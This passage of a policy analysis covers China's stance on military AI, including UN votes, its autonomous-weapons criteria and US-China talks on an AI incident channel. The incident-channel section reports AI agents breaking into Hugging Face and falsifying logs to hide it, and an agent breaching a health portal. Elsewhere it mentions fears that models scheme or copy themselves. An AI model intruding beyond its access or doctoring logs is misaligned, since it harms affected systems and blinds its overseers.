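China's support committed it to little. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report, proposals for norms and next steps, followed by a factual summary for the First Committee. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the report, published in 2025, was the first by a Secretary-General on military AI. The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June 2026, and Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes them as the first such gathering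 under UN auspices. China did not co-sponsor the resolution, although Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan did.

Even so, this is the best evidence that China does not oppose all international discussion of military AI, because it objected in none of the 14 separate votes. The resolution's sponsors were the two governments whose Blueprint China had declined to endorse fourteen months earlier. The change of forum may have mattered to China, but so may the content, since the resolution called for a meeting and the Blueprint described how armed forces should behave.

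### AI in nuclear command and control

In 2025 Mexico sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, the system of people, procedures and equipment a state uses to monitor, order and release nuclear weapons. China abstained in the First Committee vote on 31 October, which was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution as 80/23 on 1 December. China was not among the nine states that voted against it, and there were again 44 abstentions, so China almost certainly abstained a second time.

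The resolution demands human control over the whole of these systems, not only over the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and then to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows.

China has therefore accepted human control over the decision itself. It has not endorsed the Blueprint, which extends human involvement to the actions that inform and execute the decision. It also abstained on a resolution that covers the whole system and asks for published policies, even though the resolution mentions China's statement with the United States approvingly and urges other states to make similar declarations. This would be consistent with a government that accepts the basic principle but wants to avoid commitments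 beyond it.

China also abstained on the two paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. One was a warning that AI systems can malfunction, be hacked or hallucinate, producing plausible but false output, which could cause an accidental nuclear launch. The other was purely procedural and put the subject on the following year's agenda. Canada and Japan voted for the procedural paragraph even though they abstained on the resolution as a whole.

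China's abstention is harder to interpret because many other countries also abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan took the more accommodating position of abstaining. Germany, Poland and many other members of NATO, the American-led alliance that relies partly on nuclear deterrence, abstained as well.

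### The votes on autonomous weapons

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The same day, in the General Assembly's First Committee, it abstained on the draft of the Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The draft stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The United Nations lists eight countries as abstaining, including Israel, Iran and Türkiye, and five as voting against, including India and Russia. The United States voted for the draft.

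A second resolution followed in December 2024, with 166 states in favour, 3 against and 15 abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). China was not among the three opponents, which were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, but the totals do not show whether it supported the resolution or abstained. The resolution created a new UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons, in addition to the CCW's group of experts in Geneva.

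By 2025 the United States had come to oppose the resolution outright. Austria and 30 co-sponsors introduced that year's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. China abstained in the First Committee and again in the full Assembly, which adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. The United Nations reports that the Assembly encouraged further exchanges among states and called on CCW members to finish drafting the elements of a possible instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

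China also abstained on individual operative paragraphs. The first of these passed by 142 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, and even the United States voted for it. On military AI in general, by contrast, China voted in favour fourteen times. China appears more comfortable with a broad discussion of military AI than with a text that moves towards rules for a particular kind of weapon.

The First Committee took up LAWS again in October 2026. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. That total does not show how China voted. The wording had become considerably stronger since 2023, going from a request for governments' views to a call for negotiations.

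### What China counts as an unacceptable autonomous weapon

China has been asking for a ban on some autonomous weapons for years, which seems hard to reconcile with its abstentions. In April 2018 its delegates told the CCW's experts that they wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development or production. The effect of even a ban on use would depend on how China defines these weapons, and it defines them very narrowly in its papers.

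China listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper. In a July 2022 working paper, it used the same five to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

A loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, makes a good test. Suppose an army launches one to look for air-defence radars. The munition identifies a radar by its signals and attacks without human approval, but an operator is watching and can call it back until the final seconds.

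| China's criterion | What it means | Does the recallable munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task | No, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, because the operator can recall it |
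| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it attacks only radars |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, if its software stays fixed during the mission |

The munition meets only one of the five criteria for an unacceptable weapon, so Chinese diplomats can support a ban on such weapons without giving it up. It is still a lethal autonomous weapons system in the ordinary sense, because it selects and attacks its target without further human action.

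If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the munition, so it meets the criterion on termination and probably the one on autonomy. But it still attacks only radars and doesn't learn. The 2022 paper describes the five criteria as basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, so the natural reading is that a weapon must have all of them. On that reading, the ban doesn't cover a munition that nobody can stop if it is selective and its software is fixed.

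Very few real weapons would meet all five criteria. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and no sensible commander would want a weapon that he can't stop and that changes in ways he can't predict. A ban on this class would therefore require China, or any other country, to give up almost nothing.

However, China's category of acceptable weapons is stricter than its critics tend to acknowledge. An acceptable weapon must always stay under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its users must be able to respect the law of war, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Nobody can suspend the jammed munition, so it isn't acceptable, but it isn't clearly unacceptable either. China's position would be among the more demanding ones if it agreed to prohibit every weapon that falls short of "acceptable". It hasn't gone that far in its papers,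 and armies are most likely to use the weapons in between.

In November 2026 the ICRC urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its rules would allow the radar-hunting munition, with limits on its use, but prohibit a version that hunted soldiers, even if an operator could recall it. China's criteria do not distinguish between weapons that target equipment and weapons that target people, so its ban would cover neither version.

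### The CCW conference of November 2026

In early September 2026, states agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference that November considered whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, but the conference did not agree.

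The conference gave a group of government experts until 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

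China was not one of the seven sponsors or a prominent opponent. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Neither Africanews nor CNA mentions China. The CCW decides by consensus, so China could have blocked the mandate and evidently chose not to.

It is hard to say how much credit China deserves for this. China may have been content with slow progress and stayed silent in Geneva because the United States, Russia and Israel were already objecting. It may also have been willing to accept more than the conference agreed. The drafting that follows should be a better test, because the experts will have to decide which weapons to prohibit. If China insists on its five criteria, the instrument could be legally binding and still leave nearly every autonomous weapon in service.

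### The position paper of 2021 and the white paper of 2025

China has also set out its views in two documents it wrote itself. The first is the *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which it submitted to the previous CCW review conference in December 2021, more than a year before the first REAIM summit.

The paper calls on all countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It says they should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage, start wars or pursue hegemony. Weapons must remain under human control, according to the paper, and their use must comply with the law of war. The paper also calls for better technical safety, restraint in research, and risk management. It says all countries should take part in making the rules, and developing countries should have access to the technology for peaceful purposes.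 It does not prohibit any specific system or include a way to check whether states follow its advice.

The second document is more recent and covers arms control in general. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) is a white paper, an official statement of government policy, which China's State Council Information Office published between the First Committee's votes and those of the full Assembly. Its passage on military AI repeats much of the position paper. It states that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that all "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. The word "relevant" leaves room for argument about which systems it covers.

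The white paper says that military uses of AI must follow international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. It is less firm on cyberspace, where it describes China as "prudent" about applying that law. The paper also calls for quality control, a mechanism for responding to risks, measures against proliferation, and training in military ethics.

Like the Blueprint, the white paper supports human responsibility, compliance with international law, risk management and measures against proliferation. China publishes these principles itself, so disagreement with them can't be why it refused the Blueprint. But the white paper's passage on military AI doesn't cover nuclear command, legal reviews of new weapons or exchanges of information between countries about their military systems, all of which the Blueprint deals with.

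The white paper also describes China's military AI work in general terms. It says China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" but will advance its "military intelligence" in line with worldwide trends and its own defence needs. Here "military intelligence" means intelligentization, the PLA's programme of building AI into its weapons, command and planning. The white paper gives no figures for the programme and names no system that China has decided not to build, so other countries cannot use it to check whether China is keeping its promise to stay out of an arms race.

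The same chapter is much more specific about outer space. It calls a legally binding instrument the "fundamental solution" to an arms race there and promotes a draft treaty that China and Russia first submitted in 2008. For military AI, it asks for an international mechanism and a governance framework with broad consensus, but it doesn't call for a treaty. China is evidently prepared to propose binding limits on weapons in a new field when it likes the terms. It has not yet done so for military AI as a whole, and the ban it has offered on autonomous weapons covers only a class that hardly anyone would build.

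## AI in talks between the Chinese and US governments

China and the United States have put one shared position on military AI in writing. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By American accounts, China had resisted this commitment for months that year. Since the Lima meeting, the two governments have opened an AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they hold the dialogue alongside their trade talks and have described it mostly in civilian terms. There is no good evidence that China alone kept military AI off the agenda in 2026.

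| Date | Step | Was military AI discussed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, Woodside | Not in the published results | Agreement to hold AI talks and restart military talks |
| May 2024 | AI talks, Geneva | Unclear | No joint statement |
| July 2024 | Arms control talks | No session | China suspended the talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Yes | Statement on human control of nuclear use |
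| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Not in the published results | Agreement to open an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | First AI dialogue session | Not in the published accounts | No details published |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Not in the AI items | AI incident channel, plus a separate plan for a military memorandum |
| November 2026 | Military talks, Washington and Shanghai | Not in the published accounts | Exchanges on crises and encounters at sea |
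| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Yes, according to Washington | No written text on military AI |

### Woodside and Geneva

China broke off direct military talks with the US in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At a meeting in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restart those talks and to have their governments discuss the risks of advanced AI. The White House listed these as separate results, and neither included military AI.

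A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had cited unnamed sources as saying that the two presidents were about to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge in public. The public record doesn't show whether the report was wrong or one government pulled back late.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had complained beforehand about how Beijing was deploying AI in its military and security services. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, but didn't specify whether that meant military misuse. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and didn't hold another formal round for more than two years.

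### The nuclear commitment China would not make

The US government wanted China to promise that humans, not machines, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2024, when China declined to endorse the Blueprint, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to make this promise. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the US National Security Council and had helped lead the Geneva delegation, said of this promise that summer that "all countries around the world should sign up to that".

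China's position was closer to the American one than this might suggest. Experts told GZERO Media that China had signalled at the United Nations that nuclear weapons should never be used in war and that powerful weapons should stay under human control. But it had avoided a direct official statement on AI and nuclear launch. The claim that China refused comes from the American side, and it doesn't show whether Beijing objected to the principle, the wording or giving Washington something it had asked for.

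The natural place to work out the details was a separate set of talks on arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun with a single round in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry announced that China was suspending these talks over continued US arms sales to Taiwan. Because the dispute was about Taiwan, the suspension is poor evidence of China's views on military AI. But it was the second time in two years that China had stopped talks on military or nuclear matters in protest over Taiwan. A similar protest could interrupt any agreement on military AI that depends on regular meetings.

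### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the last weeks of Biden's presidency. According to the White House account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account of the meeting contained the same points.

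The first sentence applies only to the decision, so unlike the Blueprint it doesn't cover early warning. Software could still assess whether an alarm was real and recommend a response. If it reported an attack with 97% confidence, ten minutes before impact, and ranked three ways to retaliate, the leader might pick the first. Both governments could maintain that they had kept their word because a human had made the decision, even though he had no time to check the data and chose from a list that software drew up.

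The statement also doesn't cover software that assigns missiles to targets after the order, or AI used in a conventional attack that happens to hit an opponent's nuclear forces. It doesn't define "human control" or include a way to verify it. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had such control, so neither had to change anything.

The second sentence commits the two governments to even less. Its adjectives match the language of China's 2021 position paper. The text therefore combined the nuclear principle Washington wanted with a general line that Beijing had been using for three years. The two governments had still not agreed on this much before. Within a few months, China had gone from declining to make the nuclear commitment to making it publicly with its main rival, though it kept the commitment narrow.

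### The Beijing summit of May 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, describes this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. The Foreign Ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors".

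That is a civilian safety goal, and an American official set it out. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a somewhat wider agenda, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". He didn't mention weapons in the remarks Concordia AI cites.

Chinese experts were more willing to discuss military matters. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed that other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, join the Lima commitment, and that China and the United States add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed red lines for nuclear command among the subjects for the talks, along with cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud. She warned that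 China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had defined on its own.

These scholars don't speak for the government, but they published their proposals at leading Chinese universities around the time of a summit, so AI in nuclear command was evidently not a forbidden subject in China. Nothing in either government's account of the May summit suggests that officials took it up.

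### A first session inside the trade talks

Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. The first session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The Commerce Ministry's account, in Global Times, lists tariff reductions, new councils for trade and investment and the extension of a trade truce, then mentions the two sides' first dialogue on AI in a single sentence. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic language and doesn't indicate what was discussed.

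The best clue about the talks comes from the American side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a communication channel for AI incidents. There is no sign that either delegation raised military AI, or that one tried to and the other refused.

### The September summit

Trump and Xi approved the incident channel in Washington a few days later. American officials had announced plans for it before the two leaders met. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to continue the dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

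The two governments described even this modest result slightly differently. Trump likes to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. This difference is trivial, but the governments' accounts also differed in November, over something much more important.

The summit's agenda included military matters separately from AI. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. Neither government has said whether the memorandum will cover accidents involving military AI, and there is no published rule on whether the channel for AI incidents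 or the one for the armed forces would handle them.

### How an incident notice would work

Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement as of 17 November on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments had not published a list of reportable incidents either. The following account therefore relies partly on experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, and partly on inference about what any such system would need.

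Before the two governments can notify each other of AI incidents, they need to define which incidents require a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one might be required when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

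These thresholds would produce very different results. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in would meet Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which would fall outside Triolo's trigger because the portal was in neither China nor the United States. A low threshold would generate a lot of notices, many of them embarrassing, while a high one might delay the warning until after the damage was done.

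A government also has to find out about the incident. Triolo said both countries would first need rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own authorities. Even a company that wants to comply may not know what its system has done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their activity. OpenAI says it did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, which had ended on 13 July, so a reporting law would not have produced a warning any sooner.

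Triolo thought technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies should handle notifications between the two governments. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Together, these proposals suggest a routine channel between specialists and a faster one to the leaders. The Commerce Ministry hosts the dialogue on the Chinese side, but companies file their models with the CAC, so a notice would probably have to pass between the two agencies before it went to the US.

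The hardest part is deciding what to reveal. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and got into an American hospital's network, a useful warning would include the model's name, how the agent got in and whether it was still running. These details would help the hospital stop the agent, but Washington would also learn how capable the model was, what the company had done wrong and which software flaw the agent had exploited. Chinese intelligence might have preferred to keep that flaw to itself. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

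The American side would also have to believe the warning. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and a government that had launched an attack would have good reason to call it an accident. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A civilian channel could have some military benefit here, because a break-in at a power company looks much the same to the victim whether a start-up's AI agent or an army's hackers did it.

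An accident with a military system would be harder to report, because the notice would confirm that the system existed and reveal how it had failed. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents". That wording could cover military accidents, but neither government has said that it does.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He saw the dialogue mainly as a way for each government to understand the risks and build some confidence. It is reasonable to expect the same of the channel, which could also prevent a misunderstanding if both sides already trust it when they need to use it.

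### The military talks of November 2026

Officials from the Chinese and American defence ministries met in Washington on 2–3 November for the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication. Officers from the two countries then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under an older arrangement for maritime safety. They reviewed how their ships and aircraft had followed the agreed rules for encounters, according to Global Times (2026), and chose topics for 2027. The Chinese accounts of the two meetings mention neither AI nor drones. One side may still have raised uncrewed ships and aircraft, which would be an obvious subject for officers trying to prevent collisions.

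The memorandum on military crises was still unsigned in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that progress had been slow because of differing views within the US administration. Beijing had made the plan public in September. China is therefore not solely to blame for the delay, although the memorandum may have nothing to do with AI.

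### Did the November AI round take place?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Talks on human judgment could in principle include military decisions.

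Neither government appears to have published a readout of a separate AI session in November. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* covers that meeting and the leaders' hour-long conversation on 19 November, but no AI session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the leaders' discussion as the round they had promised. It is therefore unknown whether military uses came up at such a session.

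### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had discussed AI and agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human.

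The first version would be far-reaching, covering a drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target, and probably also the software that decides when to fire a ship's close-range guns at an incoming missile. The other versions would allow both, as long as a human had approved the operation as a whole. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Volný, also says that a commander might have to approve each strike or only the operation.

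China described the conversation more generally. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Read literally, that would cover military AI, but the Chinese account did not mention the military or set any limit on weapons. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. In September he had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

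VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both governments had published matching sentences in Lima, but in Shenzhen only the US said that there was an agreement on military AI, and it did so through its treasury secretary on television. If Bessent was right, the agreement is broader than the Lima statement, which is limited to nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms it, the Lima statement is stronger evidence of what China accepts.

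The same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI, though the leaders could have added the Lima sentence and brought Russia into it, much as Sun had proposed in May. The published text doesn't show whether anybody suggested this.

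### Track Two and the nuclear statement

Experts and former officials from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track Two talks. Some of them claim part of the credit for the Lima nuclear agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in such talks on military AI, said the agreement would not have been possible without years of quiet Track Two discussion of the subject. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* reports his claim and one from Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council.

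Beran said American officials used Track Two meetings to float ideas about how the military talks that China had broken off in 2022 might resume, at what level and on which subjects. She said they then took the results into formal negotiations before the Woodside summit. Her account is fairly credible because she was in the government at the time and describes a specific sequence of events. But she is about to become president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs Track Two talks, so she has an interest in their reputation.

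Shanahan's claim is harder to check. The meetings were private, and participants value them partly because they don't have to reach a public consensus. Chinese experts quite plausibly heard the case for human control there and passed it on to officials. But showing that the agreement was "only possible" because of this would require evidence from the people who approved it in Beijing, and KPBS quotes only Americans. Concordia AI credits the official Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement, yet by American accounts China was still refusing that summer, after Geneva. Track Two, Geneva and the approach of the leaders' last meeting could all have contributed.

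Unofficial talks also have limits. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in them for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said they can prepare the ground for governments but can't make up for a lack of leadership, and that they need some official support on both sides. Several participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with the talks than previous administrations had been.

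## China's own explanation, that the forum and the rules are unfair

China's Foreign Ministry named no objection to the Blueprint when a journalist asked about the Seoul summit the day after it ended. Chinese officials have instead argued more generally that all countries should write the rules for military AI at the United Nations, and that the rules should restrain powers seeking "absolute military advantage" rather than protect their lead. The complaint about the forum can't by itself explain why China refused to endorse the Blueprint, because China has endorsed other texts from outside the United Nations. The complaint about the rules is more convincing, but it implies that China would have had doubts about parts of the Blueprint in any forum.

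### The Foreign Ministry's answer in September 2024

Dragon TV, a Chinese broadcaster, noted that China had attended the summit and asked for details. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation", listed five principles that it had presented, and said that other participants had received them well. She didn't mention the Blueprint. The next question in the transcript, from the news agency AFP, was about American tariffs.

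AFP had reported China's refusal the day before, and Fortune ran the article as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). That headline was harsher than the facts, because the Blueprint bans nothing. The ministry could have answered such headlines by naming a clause it disliked, or by saying that a summit was the wrong place to settle the matter, but neither it nor state media did so. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused foreign media of having "hyped" the story, then moved on to what the Chinese delegation had said in Seoul.

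The ministry may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the South Korean hosts, or it may have had objections it preferred not to discuss. Anyone looking for China's official reasons has to piece them together from what Chinese diplomats have said on other occasions.

### "Human-centred military AI"

Mao's five principles are an established Chinese position. China repeated them in April 2025, when the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, and again at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' submission to the United Nations, contains the fullest version.

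- **Prudence and responsibility:** countries may build up legitimate defences, but they should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or to undermine the legitimate security interests of others.
- **A people-centred approach:** humans always bear the final responsibility, and "relevant weapon systems" stay under human control.
- **AI for good:** military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties.
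- **Agile governance:** governments should assess risks early, train their personnel and limit proliferation, without holding back innovation or peaceful uses.
- **Multilateralism:** the United Nations should play its "due role", and rules should rest on broad participation and extensive consensus.

China calls its overall approach "human-centred military AI". The Chinese original of the submission uses the phrase 以人为本的军事人工智能, which translators also render as "people-centred". The term gives China an alternative to "responsible AI", which the REAIM hosts use in the name of their summits.

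The term "human-centred" is as loose as "human control" in the Lima statement. China does not specify in the submission how much time or information a human needs, so an army could call a targeting program human-centred even if one officer had to approve 200 targets an hour. China offers further exchanges on the concept, so its meaning may still be negotiable.

The submission is more practical on domestic controls. China proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk and managing the riskier ones more strictly, but each country would write its own laws and ethical guidelines to suit its "national conditions". Countries would therefore share common principles and set the detailed rules themselves, whereas the Blueprint put some of the detail into an international text.

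Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, made much the same case in A Coruña. According to the ministry's summary of his speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he told governments to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage". He also repeated China's promise to stay out of an AI arms race and said the country would "maintain policy transparency".

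That last promise may be narrow. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies currently matters most. If Li meant the same for AI, China would explain what its military AI is for, but not necessarily what systems it has or how well they work.

China complained about military advantage before the REAIM summits began, so it didn't invent the argument to excuse its refusal in Seoul. Li Song, then China's arms control envoy, made the complaint when he presented the 2021 position paper, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

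### Blaming the conduct of states

Jiang Tianjiao, an arms control scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains this position in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025). Jiang writes that Beijing blames the "unilateralism of specific countries", rather than the new technologies themselves, for making the world more dangerous.

Chinese officials rarely name the United States in these complaints, but there is little doubt that they mean it. The white paper blames "a certain country" for strengthening its alliances in the Asia-Pacific and deploying intermediate-range missiles there. Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that "one certain major power" was obsessed with supremacy. China's Defence Ministry was more direct in March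 2026, when a reporter asked about the American military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Its spokesman condemned the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death.

This view gives China a serious reason to find the Blueprint inadequate. Suppose the United States used AI to coordinate satellites and interceptors well enough to shoot down most of the Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. The system could meet the Blueprint's standards on testing, law and human control, with an officer approving every interception, and still leave China far less able to deter a nuclear attack. Jiang describes a similar fear about Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence project, and about the possibility that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors.

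American officials make the same kind of argument about China. The American delegate said China was expanding its nuclear forces rapidly and opaquely, according to an automated transcript from the United Nations (*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Each government sees the other's conduct as the danger, so a rule against dangerous conduct would need a definition of "dangerous" that both accept.

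Jiang also worries that AI could overload leaders with information in a crisis, that an enemy could poison its data, and that advanced models might scheme or copy themselves. He recommends testing, backup systems and kill switches, similar to the safeguards in the Blueprint. He wants China and the United States to consider promising not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, and banning uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons, starting in places such as the Taiwan Strait. These limits would restrain both countries. Jiang doesn't speak for the government, but his proposals show that a Chinese expert can blame American conduct and still want specific rules.

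### The argument step by step

Chinese officials don't set their case out as a formal argument, but their statements support one along these lines:

1. Military AI affects the security of every country, so every country should have a say in the rules.
2. The United Nations is the forum that gives every country that say.
3. Rules written while one country is ahead will tend to protect its lead, unless they also restrain how it uses that lead.
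4. The Blueprint came from a summit outside the United Nations and does not restrain the leading power in particular.
5. China can therefore agree with most of the Blueprint's principles and still have good reason not to endorse it.

The claim about the United Nations has some independent support. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes the General Assembly's process as more formal than REAIM and more inclusive of states. China has also put effort into the UN route. China's delegation to the OPCW, the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, recalled in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言* (2025) that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in 2024. The delegation added that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI.

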